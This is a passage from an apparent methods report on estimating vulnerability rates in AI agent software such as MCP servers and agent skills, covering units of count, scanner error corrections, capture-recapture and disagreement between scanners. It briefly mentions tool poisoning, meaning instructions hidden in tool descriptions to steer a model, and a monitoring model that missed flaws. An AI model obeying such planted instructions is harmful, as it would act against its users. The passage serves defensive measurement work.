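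Other studies count tools, builds (released versions), repositories or deployed hosts. As an invented example, suppose that an MCP server has one faulty function.

| Unit | Number affected | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 6 | Three tools call the function, and two scanner rules match each tool |
| Tools | 3 | Each tool counts once |
| Builds | 5 | The developers released five versions before they fixed it |
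| Repositories | 2 | Somebody forked the project before the fix |
| Deployed hosts | 40 | People run the server on 40 machines |
| Companies | 12 | Some companies run it on several machines |

All six numbers are correct, but converting one into another requires information that studies often don't publish. For example, *Exposed by Design* covers 414 servers and reports 687 tools that can run shell commands without a login. One server can offer dozens of these tools, so the figure doesn't show how many servers are affected. Dividing the 68 advisories filed in the study by 414 doesn't give the share of vulnerable servers either, because an advisory describes a software package, which may run on several servers, and one server may need several advisories.

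The denominator also affects the reported rate. The findings in *Agent Smith in Action* average 2.7 per server but only 0.3 per tool. Counting each build separately can give a few projects far more weight than others, as one server in the official MCP registry had published 1,159 versions.

### Companies as the unit

A company is usually the largest unit of count, and larger units tend to have higher rates because a single flaw anywhere in a unit makes the whole unit count as vulnerable. If each software package independently has a 5% chance of being vulnerable, a company that uses 30 packages has a 79% chance of using at least one vulnerable package.

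This effect probably contributes to a figure from Orca Security, which sells cloud security products. Of the organisations that use AI packages, 81% had at least one known vulnerability (Tarre, 2026, *Most AI cloud vulnerabilities remain unpatched, Orca says*). An earlier Orca report had put the share at 62%. The newer report covered more than 1,200 organisations. The rise could mean that packages have become less safe, that organisations are using more of them, or that the group Orca studied has changed.

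Black Kite, which rates the security of suppliers, scanned 18,160 AI companies from the outside and reported that 34.2% had at least one critical unpatched vulnerability. Hinton (2026) explains in *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws* that the figure comes from matching software versions to known flaws. Developers sometimes add a fix to an old version without changing its number, which an outside scan can't detect. Black Kite's research chief, Ferhat Dikbiyik, therefore calls a match "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole".

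Black Kite looked more closely at one flaw, Rapid Reset, which lets attackers overload servers that use HTTP/2, a version of the protocol behind the web. Version matching flagged 2,902 companies. Direct tests confirmed that 963 were exposed and that 1,059 had HTTP/2 switched off, but Black Kite could not verify the other 880. The share of flagged companies that were exposed was therefore between 33% and 64%. Dikbiyik regards Rapid Reset as a stricter case than most, so this range can't be used to correct the 34.2%.

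One widespread flaw can also account for much of a rate for companies. Black Kite found that 9.8% of the companies had at least one flaw that attackers are known to exploit, but the share was 5.5% when Rapid Reset was excluded.

The figures describe a company's visible systems, including ordinary web servers, rather than its AI product or open-source AI software in general. A flaw in a single open-source tool can be much rarer. Black Kite found a known exploited flaw in n8n, a workflow automation tool that often connects to AI services, at 93 companies (0.5%).

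Black Kite's data on stolen employee logins, which are not software flaws, show how strongly company size can affect the share of companies affected by a security problem. Black Kite found stolen logins at 1.7% of companies with ten or fewer employees and 47.3% of those with 251 to 1,000. If the small companies averaged five employees and employees at all companies carried the same risk, a company with 500 employees would have an 82% chance of at least one stolen login. The larger companies' actual rate is well below that, so they could have a lower risk per employee despite a far higher rate per company. Black Kite has not analysed the data per employee.

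### Four correct rates from one dataset

An invented dataset has 100 projects, and every finding in it is correct. One group consists of an original project and 30 exact copies.

| Group | Projects | Findings in each | Downloads of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, no flaws | 4 | 0 | 200,000 |
| Popular, flawed | 1 | 46 | 105,000 |
| Original and its copies, flawed | 31 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Other small projects, flawed | 5 | 6 | 1,000 |
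| Other small projects, no flaws | 59 | 0 | 1,000 |

Four headlines could describe these projects:

- **Findings per project:** There are 200 findings in 100 projects, an average of 2.0.
- **Share with at least one finding:** 37 of the 100 projects are flawed, or 37%.
- **Share weighted by downloads:** Flawed projects account for 141,000 of the million downloads, or 14.1%.
- **Share after removing copies:** Without the 30 copies, 7 of 70 projects are flawed, or 10%.

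The average of 2.0 findings per project gives a rough idea of how much there is to fix, but it doesn't show that 63 projects have none and one has 46. The 37% is the chance that a project picked at random from the list is flawed. Weighting by downloads comes closer to what users encounter, although automated systems also download packages, so downloads aren't a count of users. The 10% is the share of separate pieces of software that have flaws.

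The download-weighted share of projects with at least one finding depends heavily on a few projects. If a reviewer found one flaw in one of the four popular projects that had none, the weighted share would rise from 14.1% to 34.1%, while the unweighted share would rise only from 37% to 38%. Studies that weight by downloads should therefore check their most popular projects with particular care.

### Finding and removing copies

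Copies are common enough in AI software to affect results. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) compared 137,470 agent skills and found that 66.8% closely matched at least one other. Removing exact copies left 117,454 skills. Grouping close matches as well reduced the original collection by a factor of 2.45, to about 56,000. A study that removes only exact copies would still count many skills more than once.

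The largest group contains 61,651 skills, or 45% of the collection. If they all had the same flaw, at least 45% of the listed skills would be vulnerable, but after grouping they would count as one of about 56,000 items.

*Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (2026) also found extensive copying among MCP servers, among skills, and between the two. Its researchers compared repositories automatically and checked samples of the matches by hand. They concluded that counting repositories and tools is not enough to judge how diverse the software is.

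Whether to remove copies depends on the research question. In a study of how often developers make a mistake, 30 copies of one project count as one piece of evidence. For someone planning repairs, each copy in use may need its own patch, since fixing the original doesn't update the others. Near-copies are harder to handle because they can differ in the line that contains the flaw. If a fork still has a flaw that was fixed in the original, removing the fork as a duplicate would leave a vulnerable project out of the count.

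## Scanner accuracy and how to correct a reported rate

Scanners make mistakes even when the sample and unit of count are carefully chosen. False alarms raise the reported rate and missed flaws lower it. Researchers can correct for both only if they know how often each occurs in the software they are studying.

### A census with hand-checked findings

*Same Name, Different Server* reports raw and corrected rates side by side. Its author downloaded the official MCP registry in August 2026 and obtained code for 14,353 of the 21,643 servers, taking at most 40 files from each repository. A scanner searched the code for 31 patterns, grouped into eight classes of flaw. It flagged 2,183 servers (15.2%), including 1,599 (11.14% of those scanned) with at least one finding in a class the study rates as high severity.

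The author then labelled 414 items by hand, of which 294 were the scanner's findings and 120 were files in which it had found nothing. There were 42 findings from each of seven classes, with no more than one from any server. The eighth class, tool poisoning (instructions to the model hidden in a tool's description), had no findings to check. The author shuffled the items so that any gradual change in labelling standards would affect all classes alike, and counted undecidable cases as false alarms.

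| Class | Correct findings | Precision | Observed rate | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated network exposure | 30 of 42 | 0.71 | 9.57% | 6.83% | 5.40–7.92% |
| Unpinned dependency | 39 of 42 | 0.93 | 2.96% | 2.75% | 2.40–2.89% |
| Unchecked outbound request | 30 of 42 | 0.71 | 1.33% | 0.95% | 0.75–1.10% |
| Command injection | 7 of 42 | 0.17 | 1.06% | 0.18% | 0.09–0.32% |
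| Overly broad permissions | 10 of 42 | 0.24 | 0.88% | 0.21% | 0.12–0.34% |
| Insecure handling of secrets | 16 of 42 | 0.38 | 0.69% | 0.26% | 0.17–0.37% |
| Forwarding a caller's login token | 33 of 42 | 0.79 | 0.68% | 0.54% | 0.44–0.60% |

The correction multiplies each observed rate by the scanner's precision for that class. For command injection, the scanner flagged 152 of 14,353 servers, or 1.06%. Seven of the 42 findings checked were correct, so the corrected rate is 1.06% × 7/42 = 0.18%, or about 25 servers. The interval is wide because the sample is small, running from about 13 to 46 servers. The correction moves command injection from the fourth most common class to the least common.

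Network exposure, command injection and token forwarding are the three classes with findings that are rated high severity. Their corrected rates add up to about 7.6%, compared with the raw 11.14%. Adding the lower ends of their intervals, and then the upper ends, gives a rough range of 5.9% to 8.8%. Network exposure accounts for nine-tenths of the total, so the corrected figure depends heavily on the 42 labels for that class.

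Pooled precision across the 294 findings was 56%, but this figure gives every class equal weight. Weighting the classes by how many servers the scanner flagged in each gives about 66%. Neither figure would be good for correcting the reported rate of a single class.

One person assigned all the labels, so the study could not measure agreement between reviewers. The intervals cover only sampling error, not errors of judgment. The author also used checks of individual findings to correct a rate for servers. If a server has three command injection findings and each independently has a one-in-six chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 42%. The correction may therefore be too severe for servers with several findings.

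### Why precision does not carry over

As the earlier example of 1,000 servers showed, a scanner's precision depends on how common flaws are. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for medical tests:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The top line is the share of all items that the scanner flags correctly, and the bottom line is the share that it flags at all. For the scanner in the example, with a recall of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the results are:

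| True share of flawed servers | Share the scanner flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.7% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 13.5% | 30% |
| 20% | 24% | 67% |
| 50% | 45% | 89% |

Among 1,000 servers of which 1% are flawed, the scanner correctly flags eight and wrongly flags 99, for a flagged share of 10.7%. Multiplying that share by the 30% precision from the 5% population would give a corrected rate of 3.2%, more than three times the true rate. The flagged share alone is also a poor guide to the true rate, because it rises by only about a quarter when the true rate rises fivefold, from 1% to 5%.

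A scanner can therefore have low precision even if it rarely flags sound servers. In the MCP census, about 127 of the 152 servers flagged for command injection were probably sound. That is less than 1% of the sound servers scanned, which implies a specificity of about 99%, even though precision was 17%. At the same false alarm rate, precision is lower for rarer flaws. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a study of online content, calculates that if 0.1% of items are real cases, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections wrong.

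Recall and specificity don't depend directly on prevalence, so they usually carry over to other projects better than precision does, though they can still vary with the software. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on files with different numbers of flaws. In C code, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws in files with one flaw but only 39% in files with nine. A recall figure from test files with few flaws could therefore be far too high for counting flaws in a neglected project, where files may have many. Finding three or four of nine flaws is still enough to show that a file has some.

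### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is with an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 that uses recall and specificity instead of precision. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it as follows:

1. A scanner flags some flawed items and some sound ones, so: observed rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).
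2. Multiplying out and collecting the terms gives: observed rate = true rate × (recall + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity).
3. Solving for the true rate gives: **true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)**.

For the example scanner, which flagged 13.5% of servers, the correction gives (0.135 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.035 / 0.7 = 5%, which is the true rate. The numerator subtracts the 10% that the scanner would flag even if every server were sound. Dividing by the denominator then scales up the remainder to allow for missed flaws and for the fact that some servers are not sound.

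Multiplying the reported rate by precision, as the MCP census does, would give 13.5% × 40/135, or 4%. This removes the false alarms but doesn't add the flawed servers the scanner missed. Dividing the 4% by the recall of 80% gives 5%, the same answer as the Rogan-Gladen formula. The census could not divide by recall because nobody knows the scanner's recall across the registry, and it describes its corrected rates as lower bounds. If recall for high-severity flaws were below about 68%, the true rate would be higher than the raw 11.14%, even though the published corrected rate is lower than the raw one.

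*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) applied the full correction to AI software. Its scanner, SkillScan, flagged 26.1% of 31,132 agent skills. Two security researchers independently labelled 200 other skills held out from the scanner's development and judged 63 vulnerable. SkillScan had flagged 52 of those 63 (82.5% recall) and left 129 of the other 137 unflagged (94.2% specificity). Correcting for both error rates gives 26.5%.

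The rate barely changed because the errors almost cancelled out. At these error rates, SkillScan would miss vulnerable skills making up 4.6% of the collection and wrongly flag non-vulnerable skills making up 4.3%. This balance depends on the share of skills that are vulnerable. If only 5% of skills were vulnerable, the same scanner would flag 9.7% of them all.

The study gives a 95% interval of 23.1% to 30.2%. The variance formula from Edwards and colleagues, applied to the study's published counts, gives a wider interval of roughly 21% to 31%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 labelled skills, so scanning another 30,000 skills would hardly narrow the interval.

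The correction also assumes the reviewers' labels are correct. The team counted deliberate malice, careless code and merely dangerous patterns as vulnerabilities, so 26.5% estimates the share of skills its reviewers would have labelled vulnerable, not the share that are exploitable. When the researchers ran 25 high-severity skills that SkillScan had flagged with high confidence, 18 behaved as predicted, four gave unclear results and three were false alarms. All three false alarms were security tools with legitimate reasons to read credentials.

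### When the answer is impossible

The Rogan-Gladen formula returns a negative number whenever the observed rate is lower than the false alarm rate. If the scanner from the example flagged 8% of a new collection, the formula would give (0.08 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.7, or −2.9%. A scanner that wrongly flags 10% of sound servers should flag at least about 10% of any collection, even one with no flaws. Either the scanner flagged unusually few servers by chance, or its specificity in this collection is higher than 90%. An observed rate above the scanner's recall gives an estimated true rate above 100%.

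Researchers often replace a negative estimate with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) and *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* do. This is reasonable when the estimate is only slightly below zero, but a reader who sees only "0%" may take it as evidence that there are no flaws. Publishing the raw result too would be better, because an impossible value can be a sign that the error rates came from unsuitable software.

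Possible values can be badly wrong as well. When flaws are rare, a small error in specificity matters more than a large one in recall:

| Assumed recall | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate if the scanner flags 13.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89% | 3.6% |
| 80% | 90% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 91% | 6.3% |
| 70% | 90% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 4.4% |

Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of the same problem. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests were positive, or 5.3%. Another study had measured the test's specificity as 96.9%, but from only 32 people without HIV. The corrected rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so a 95% interval would run from below zero to nearly 10%. The correction probably removed some bias, but the resulting estimate was too imprecise to be of much use.

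No version of the correction helps if the scanner finds nothing, because the formula can then return only zero or a negative number, however many vulnerabilities the scanner missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about a set of conversations in which a language model used to check the work of AI agents raised no flags.

The scanner in the MCP census found no tool poisoning on 14,353 servers, and the study gives an upper limit of 0.03%. That limit applies to the rate at which the scanner flags servers. The actual rate of poisoning could be higher because, as the author notes, the scanner's patterns would miss disguised instructions. The denominator may also be too large, since the scanner looked for poisoning in tool descriptions and extracted these from only 4,238 repositories. With that denominator, the upper limit would be about 0.09%, still only for undisguised poisoning.

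### Popularity and other comparisons

People choosing an MCP server often look at how many GitHub users have starred it. *Same Name, Different Server* found almost no correlation between a server's stars and its number of findings. The share of servers with high-severity findings was highest in the second-lowest tenth by stars (18.6%) and lowest in the top tenth (7.5%), with no steady trend in between.

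Popular servers also tend to have more code, which gives a scanner more to flag. After adjusting for size, age and a few other characteristics, the study found that the odds of a high-severity finding were about a fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for one with none. But having 2.7 times as many files nearly doubled the odds. Stars may therefore be a useful sign when comparing otherwise similar servers, but servers are seldom that similar. All the characteristics together explained little of the variation.

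These comparisons use raw findings, so differences in scanner accuracy could account for part of them. Suppose that 5% of both small and large servers are flawed and that the scanner's recall is 80% for each. If its specificity is 95% for small servers and 85% for large ones, it will flag 8.8% of the small servers and 18.3% of the large ones. Large servers will look about twice as risky even though the two groups are equally safe. Scanner error could also explain part of the gap in the census, where 44.2% of servers using an outdated connection method had high-severity findings, compared with 12.3% of those using its replacement, but a gap that large is harder to explain by scanner error alone.

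Edwards and colleagues advise using separate error rates for each group if accuracy differs between groups. That requires labels from every group, and the uncertainty from each group adds up when the groups are compared. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) separately corrected the rates for two conditions in a test of language models. The interval for the difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, so it was unclear which condition had the higher rate after correction.

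### How false alarms add up

Most scanners apply many rules, and studies usually count a project as vulnerable if any rule flags it. If each of k rules wrongly flags a share f of sound projects, and the rules err independently, the share of sound projects with at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If a scanner has 31 rules that each have a false alarm rate of 2%, and their false alarms are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47%. The scanner's specificity is therefore only about 53%, even though each rule's is 98%.

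| Rules, each with 2% false alarms | Sound projects flagged at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 31 | 47% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 150 | 95% |

If 5% of projects were flawed and the 31 rules caught all of them, the scanner would report that 49% were vulnerable, and about nine in ten of the flagged projects would have no flaw. A later version of a scanner with more rules can also report a higher rate for software that hasn't changed.

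Real rules are rarely independent. The share of sound projects with a false alarm could range from 2%, if all 31 rules gave false alarms on the same projects, to 62%, if no two did. The scanner in the MCP census also has 31 patterns, but it flagged only 15.2% of servers. Even if all of those flags were false, an average false alarm rate of about 0.5% per pattern would explain them, assuming the patterns were independent. The scanner's exceptions for comments and sample passwords probably help keep false alarms down.

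Combining scanners has a similar effect. SkillScan marks a skill for review if either a rule-based scanner or LLM Guard, a collection of text classifiers, flags it. This step selected 41% of the skills, and a language model then reviewed them, which reduced the flagged share to 26.1%. In the labelled sample, the rules alone had a precision of 71.4% and a recall of 91.2%, while the whole process had a precision of 86.7% and a recall of 82.5%. The extra review removed false alarms but also some real flaws.

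Requiring two scanners to agree is stricter still. If each flags 80% of flawed projects and 2% of sound ones, and their errors are independent, both will flag 64% of flawed projects and 0.04% of sound ones. Neither rule for combining scanners gives the true rate without a correction.

### Why a low miss rate can be misleading

The MCP census found a real flaw in two of the 120 unflagged files, a miss rate of 1.7% (95% interval 0.5% to 5.9%). Both flaws were token forwarding. The study reports recall of 0.94 to 1.00 across classes within the labelled sample. The 0.94 for token forwarding appears to be 33/35, based on 33 correct findings and the two missed flaws.

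That figure is weak evidence of recall across the registry, as the author acknowledges. The author checked 42 token-forwarding findings from the 98 servers flagged for that flaw, but only 120 of more than 240,000 unflagged files. If those 120 are typical, each missed flaw among them represents about 2,000 files, so around 4,000 files would have missed flaws. Even at the low end of the interval, there would be more than 1,000.

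The miss rate is also per file, and the scanner examined about 17 files per server. If each file independently had a 1.7% chance of containing a missed flaw, 25% of servers would have at least one. At the low end of the miss rate's interval, the share would be about 8%. Two cases judged by one person are far too few to support either estimate, and flaws may be concentrated in a few projects. But the calculation shows that a miss rate of 1.7% per file doesn't necessarily mean a small correction to the rate for servers.

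Measuring recall properly takes many known flaws. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that about 100 are needed to estimate a recall of 50% to within ten percentage points. If 5% of projects were flawed, reviewers would have to examine about 2,000 projects to find 100 flawed ones. For command injection, at the corrected rate of 0.18%, they would have to examine about 56,000 MCP servers, more than twice as many as the registry contains.

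Running many scanners doesn't guarantee a complete list either. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compiled 194 credentials exposed in live web applications and tested nine scanners on them. All nine missed 27 (13.9%), which only manual analysis had found. The true share missed could be higher, because the list leaves out any credentials that manual analysis also missed.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

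*The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) discusses applying capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals they can't see, to undiscovered vulnerabilities. To count the frogs in a pond, a researcher catches some, marks and releases them, and later catches a second group. If a quarter of the second group have marks, the first catch probably included about a quarter of all the frogs.

Two analysers can play the part of the two catches. If the first confirms a flaws, the second confirms b, and m flaws appear on both lists, then m/b estimates the first analyser's recall. Dividing a by that recall gives the estimated total:

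total = a × b / m

*Agent Smith in Action* provides the necessary counts for its 100 sampled servers. SCAN-MCP had 105 confirmed single-tool flaws and AI-Infra-Guard had 70, with 27 in common. The estimated total is 105 × 70 / 27, or about 272. Together the two analysers found 148 different flaws, so about 124 would remain undiscovered. The other analysers on the same servers give very different answers:

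| Analyser paired with SCAN-MCP | Its confirmed flaws | Shared with SCAN-MCP | Found by at least one of the pair | Estimated total | Implied recall of SCAN-MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 27 | 22 | 110 | 129 | 81% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 70 | 27 | 148 | 272 | 39% |
| Language model alone | 58 | 14 | 149 | 435 | 24% |

The Semgrep estimate of 129 flaws must be too low, because SCAN-MCP and AI-Infra-Guard had already found 148. Sampling error probably doesn't fully explain the gap. Chapman's version of the formula, which reduces bias in small samples, gives 128. The variance formula in *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 109 to 147, so even the upper limit is just below 148.

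The more likely problem is that capture-recapture assumes the two analysers find flaws independently, but some flaws are easier for every analyser to find. If there are 200 flaws, 100 easy and 100 hard, and each analyser finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, each finds 90 in all. Even if they work independently within each group, both will find about 65 of the same flaws, and the formula will give a total of about 125 instead of 200. Semgrep's rules and SCAN-MCP both look for recognisable dangerous calls, so a large overlap between their findings is unsurprising.

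Different language models may also find the same flaws. Clemens Lang of Red Hat's cryptography team reports that separate groups using language models were submitting the same flaws before anyone had published them (Lang, 2026). If researchers treated those groups as independent, they would infer from the heavy overlap that few flaws remained, even though the models might all be missing the same ones.

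The estimate can also be too high when two analysers specialise in different kinds of flaw, because they will have few findings in common even if each finds nearly everything in its own area. In an extreme case, SkillScan's rules flagged 11,703 skills and LLM Guard flagged 1,272, with only 128 in common. The formula would give a total of about 116,000 vulnerable skills, nearly four times the number in the study. Many of the flags were also false alarms, which makes the formula even less suitable.

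Matching the two lists is another source of error. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how mistakes in identifying animals from DNA create "ghost" individuals that researchers never catch again, which inflates the estimated population. Estimates of the number of flaws can be inflated in the same way if one analyser labels a flaw as injection, another labels it as poor access control, and researchers count it as two. Such mismatches might partly explain why SCAN-MCP finds so few of the same flaws as the language model used alone, even though both rely on the same main model. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects capture-recapture for fuzzing results because it is unclear when two crashes come from the same vulnerability and because the results are not independent.

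With only two lists, there may be no sign that an estimate is bad. The Semgrep result is obviously too low only because other analysers examined the same servers. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many AI agents' actions were missing from incomplete logs, and could check the estimates against a complete record. In simulations with three sources and exact matching, the 95% interval contained the true number about 95% of the time if actions went missing at random. That share fell to 19% when losses were a fifth higher for actions that one of the sources could not record, but the intervals were barely wider.

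Theodoro got much better results in a live test by combining sources that failed in different ways. Two activity logs, which often lost data in the same outages, produced an interval containing the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of the system's final state raised this to 269. For software flaws, this suggests pairing a scanner with a very different method, such as attacking the running program or doing a manual audit that doesn't start from the scanner's findings. Flaws that are hard for both methods to find would still make the estimate too low.

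## Scanners that disagree or give no verdict

Checking a scanner against human labels is slow, so many studies compare scanners with each other. This can show that two scanners disagree, but not which is right. Some comparisons also leave out the items on which a scanner gave no answer, which can make that scanner look much better than it is.

### Overlap and chance-corrected agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is overlap, also called the Jaccard index. It is the number of items that both scanners flag, divided by the number that at least one of them flags. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, measured it on 67,453 agent skills from ClawHub, the public skill registry for an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw. They compared three scanners:

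- **VirusTotal** combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines and looks mainly for known malware.
- **A static scanner** uses rules to find risky patterns in a skill's code and text.
- **SkillSpector**, from NVIDIA, uses rules and a language model to judge what a skill's instructions would let an agent do.

VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills and the static scanner flagged 4,434. Both flagged 586 and at least one flagged 9,073, so the overlap was 6.5%.

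Overlap ignores the skills that neither scanner flags. If these count as agreement too, the two scanners gave the same answer on 87.4% of skills, which sounds far better. But each scanner leaves more than 90% of skills unflagged, so they would agree on 86.7% even if they chose their flags at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

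Here it is (0.874 − 0.867) / (1 − 0.867), or about 0.05, barely better than chance.

Both measures also depend on how many items each scanner flags. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills, nearly half the registry. Even if those had included all 4,434 skills that the static scanner flagged, the two scanners would have agreed on only 13.5% of them.

| Pair of scanners | Skills both flagged | Overlap | Highest possible overlap | Kappa |
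|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static scanner | 586 | 6.5% | 84.9% | 0.054 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 9.4% | 15.9% | 0.045 |
| Static scanner and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 10.4% | 13.5% | 0.082 |

Koc and colleagues stress that no pair of scanners overlaps by more than 10.4%. The static scanner and SkillSpector reach that figure, which is about three-quarters of the maximum possible for them, since SkillSpector flagged far more skills. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that the static scanner flagged. The difference in counts also limits kappa for this pair to about 0.14. The low overlap between VirusTotal and the static scanner is more informative, because those two flagged similar numbers of skills and could have agreed on most of them.

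### Why scanners disagree

Scanners can disagree because they look for different things. If one scanner looks for known malware and another for passwords left in the code, they could flag entirely different skills and every flag could be correct.

Scanners can also look for the same thing but set different thresholds. Suppose two scanners agree on the risk score of each of 1,000 skills, but one flags the 400 riskiest and the other only the 40 riskiest. Of the skills flagged by either scanner, only 10% are flagged by both, and their kappa is 0.12, even though they rank the skills identically.

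The share of skills that a scanner flags can depend heavily on whether "suspicious" ratings count. In the June 2026 data in *After the Party*, VirusTotal rated 4,643 skills in the ClawHub registry "suspicious" and 210 "malicious". Counting both gives a rate of about 7.7%, while counting only the malicious ones gives 0.3%. The registry's language-model scanner rated 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious.

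The remaining cause of disagreement is scanner error. If two scanners each wrongly flag a random 5% of 1,000 sound skills, each raises 50 false alarms, but only two or three skills would probably be on both lists. Scanners also disagree when one misses a real flaw that the other catches.

The overlap between scanners' findings doesn't show whether they disagree because of different thresholds, different targets or errors. Raw scores or severity labels can show a difference in thresholds, and documentation can show a difference in targets. Measuring error requires reference labels. High agreement doesn't rule out error, because scanners with similar rules may make the same mistakes.

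### Three scanners on ClawHub

All three ClawHub scanners flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the registry. If each had flagged its share at random, about 167 skills would have had three flags, so the agreement is small but well above chance.

At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills (52.8%), and 81.9% of those were flagged by only one. SkillSpector accounts for 91% of these single flags. The 81.9% is therefore mostly a result of SkillSpector flagging far more skills than the other two scanners.

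Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they look for different things, not because they are deficient. Several of these researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation or for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. Some of their evidence is persuasive. Only about 10% of the skills include code files, so antivirus engines have little to examine in most of them, while SkillSpector can assess written instructions. SkillSpector gave its top risk score of 100 to a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files, while the registry rated the same skill clean. Both results are reasonable, since the skill has access to private notes but copies them openly.

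The registry's own verdicts are weaker evidence, because ClawHub's review system, ClawScan, is a language model that reads the three scanners' results. A flag from VirusTotal may therefore have influenced its verdict. ClawScan rated 61.9% of skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills and SkillSpector only 14, a gap the researchers attribute to the tools inspecting different things.

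Different targets also can't easily explain why SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 skills (6.8%). It flagged 49% of all skills, so it would have flagged about 100 of the 206 even if its flags were unrelated to malice. Missing results are one possible reason. SkillSpector had no usable result for 1,247 skills, and the study counts these as "not flagged". If many of the 206 were among them, the 6.8% is a poor measure of what SkillSpector can detect.

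The reported rate for the same 67,453 skills could therefore be 0.3% (malicious verdicts only), 0.7% (flagged by all three scanners), 38% (suspicious or malicious verdicts) or 53% (flagged by at least one scanner). The researchers do not estimate prevalence because none of these labels came from people.

### Five scanners on Skills.sh

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on Skills.sh, a marketplace that lists skills hosted on GitHub. The marketplace already showed results from three scanners. The researchers added Cisco's skill scanner and one of their own based on GPT-5.3, and 27,111 skills had results from all five.

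| Number of scanners that flagged the skill | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18,709 | 69.0% |
| One | 6,032 | 22.2% |
| Two | 1,629 | 6.0% |
| Three | 540 | 2.0% |
| Four | 168 | 0.6% |
| Five | 33 | 0.1% |

The reported rate could range from 0.1% to 31%, depending on how many scanners must agree to flag a skill. As on ClawHub, the scanners' individual flag rates limit how often they can agree. Across all the Skills.sh skills that each scanner examined, these rates ranged from 3.8% for Socket to 27.3% for the GPT-5.3 scanner, so all five could flag the same skill in at most about 4% of cases. If each scanner flagged skills at random at its own rate, the expected number flagged by all five would be less than one in the whole set, far below the actual 33.

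Some published agreement rates also depend on which scanner's flagged skills are used as the denominator. The GPT-5.3 scanner flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco's scanner flagged, while Cisco's scanner flagged 10.2% of the skills that the GPT-5.3 scanner flagged. The number of skills flagged by both is the same in each case, but the second percentage is lower because the GPT-5.3 scanner flagged about three times as many skills in total.

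### Adding repository context

Some behaviour looks suspicious only in isolation. A skill that reads cloud credentials, for example, may make sense in a repository for a tool that deploys software to the cloud. Holzbauer and colleagues tested how many flags would remain once a reviewer could see the surrounding project.

Researchers started with 8,153 combinations of a skill and a repository that both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 scanner had flagged. They drew 3,000 at random and obtained the code for 2,887. A language model then compared each skill with parts of the project's documentation and code. Only 15 of the 2,887 combinations (0.52%) remained suspicious.

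This is good evidence that many of the original flags were false alarms, if a flag is meant to indicate malice. But the 0.52% is a share of skills that two scanners had already flagged, not of all skills. It also covers only cases in which the skill matched its repository and the repository itself looked suspicious, so it might exclude a malicious skill in an otherwise innocent project. Another 121 combinations (4.2%) scored low for repository context, meaning that the surrounding project gave little support for the skill or was itself immature.

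The manual check covered only 20 repositories, 18 of which were still available. Two researchers judged all 18 benign. If 15% of the repositories had been malicious, a random sample of 18 would still contain no malicious ones about 5% of the time.

Repository context is also weak evidence about vulnerabilities. A well-meant skill in a respectable project can still pass unchecked text to a shell. The 0.52% figure therefore can't replace the 26.1% from *Agent Skills in the Wild*, which also counted careless code.

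### Contrast Security's 5% figure

Contrast Security (2026), a company that sells application security products, claims in a flyer that "AI scanners agree with each other 5% of the time". The figure also appears in the headline of a news report, *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026).

In Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*, three scanners produced 59 different findings on one Java application of 50,000 lines. Of these, 42 came from only one scanner each, and three (5%) came from all three scanners. All the scanners used Anthropic's Claude models. Two were Contrast Security's own set-ups, one simple and one with several specialised agents, and the third was a test version of Anthropic's Claude Security. The result therefore describes one family of models on one ordinary business application, not AI scanners in general.

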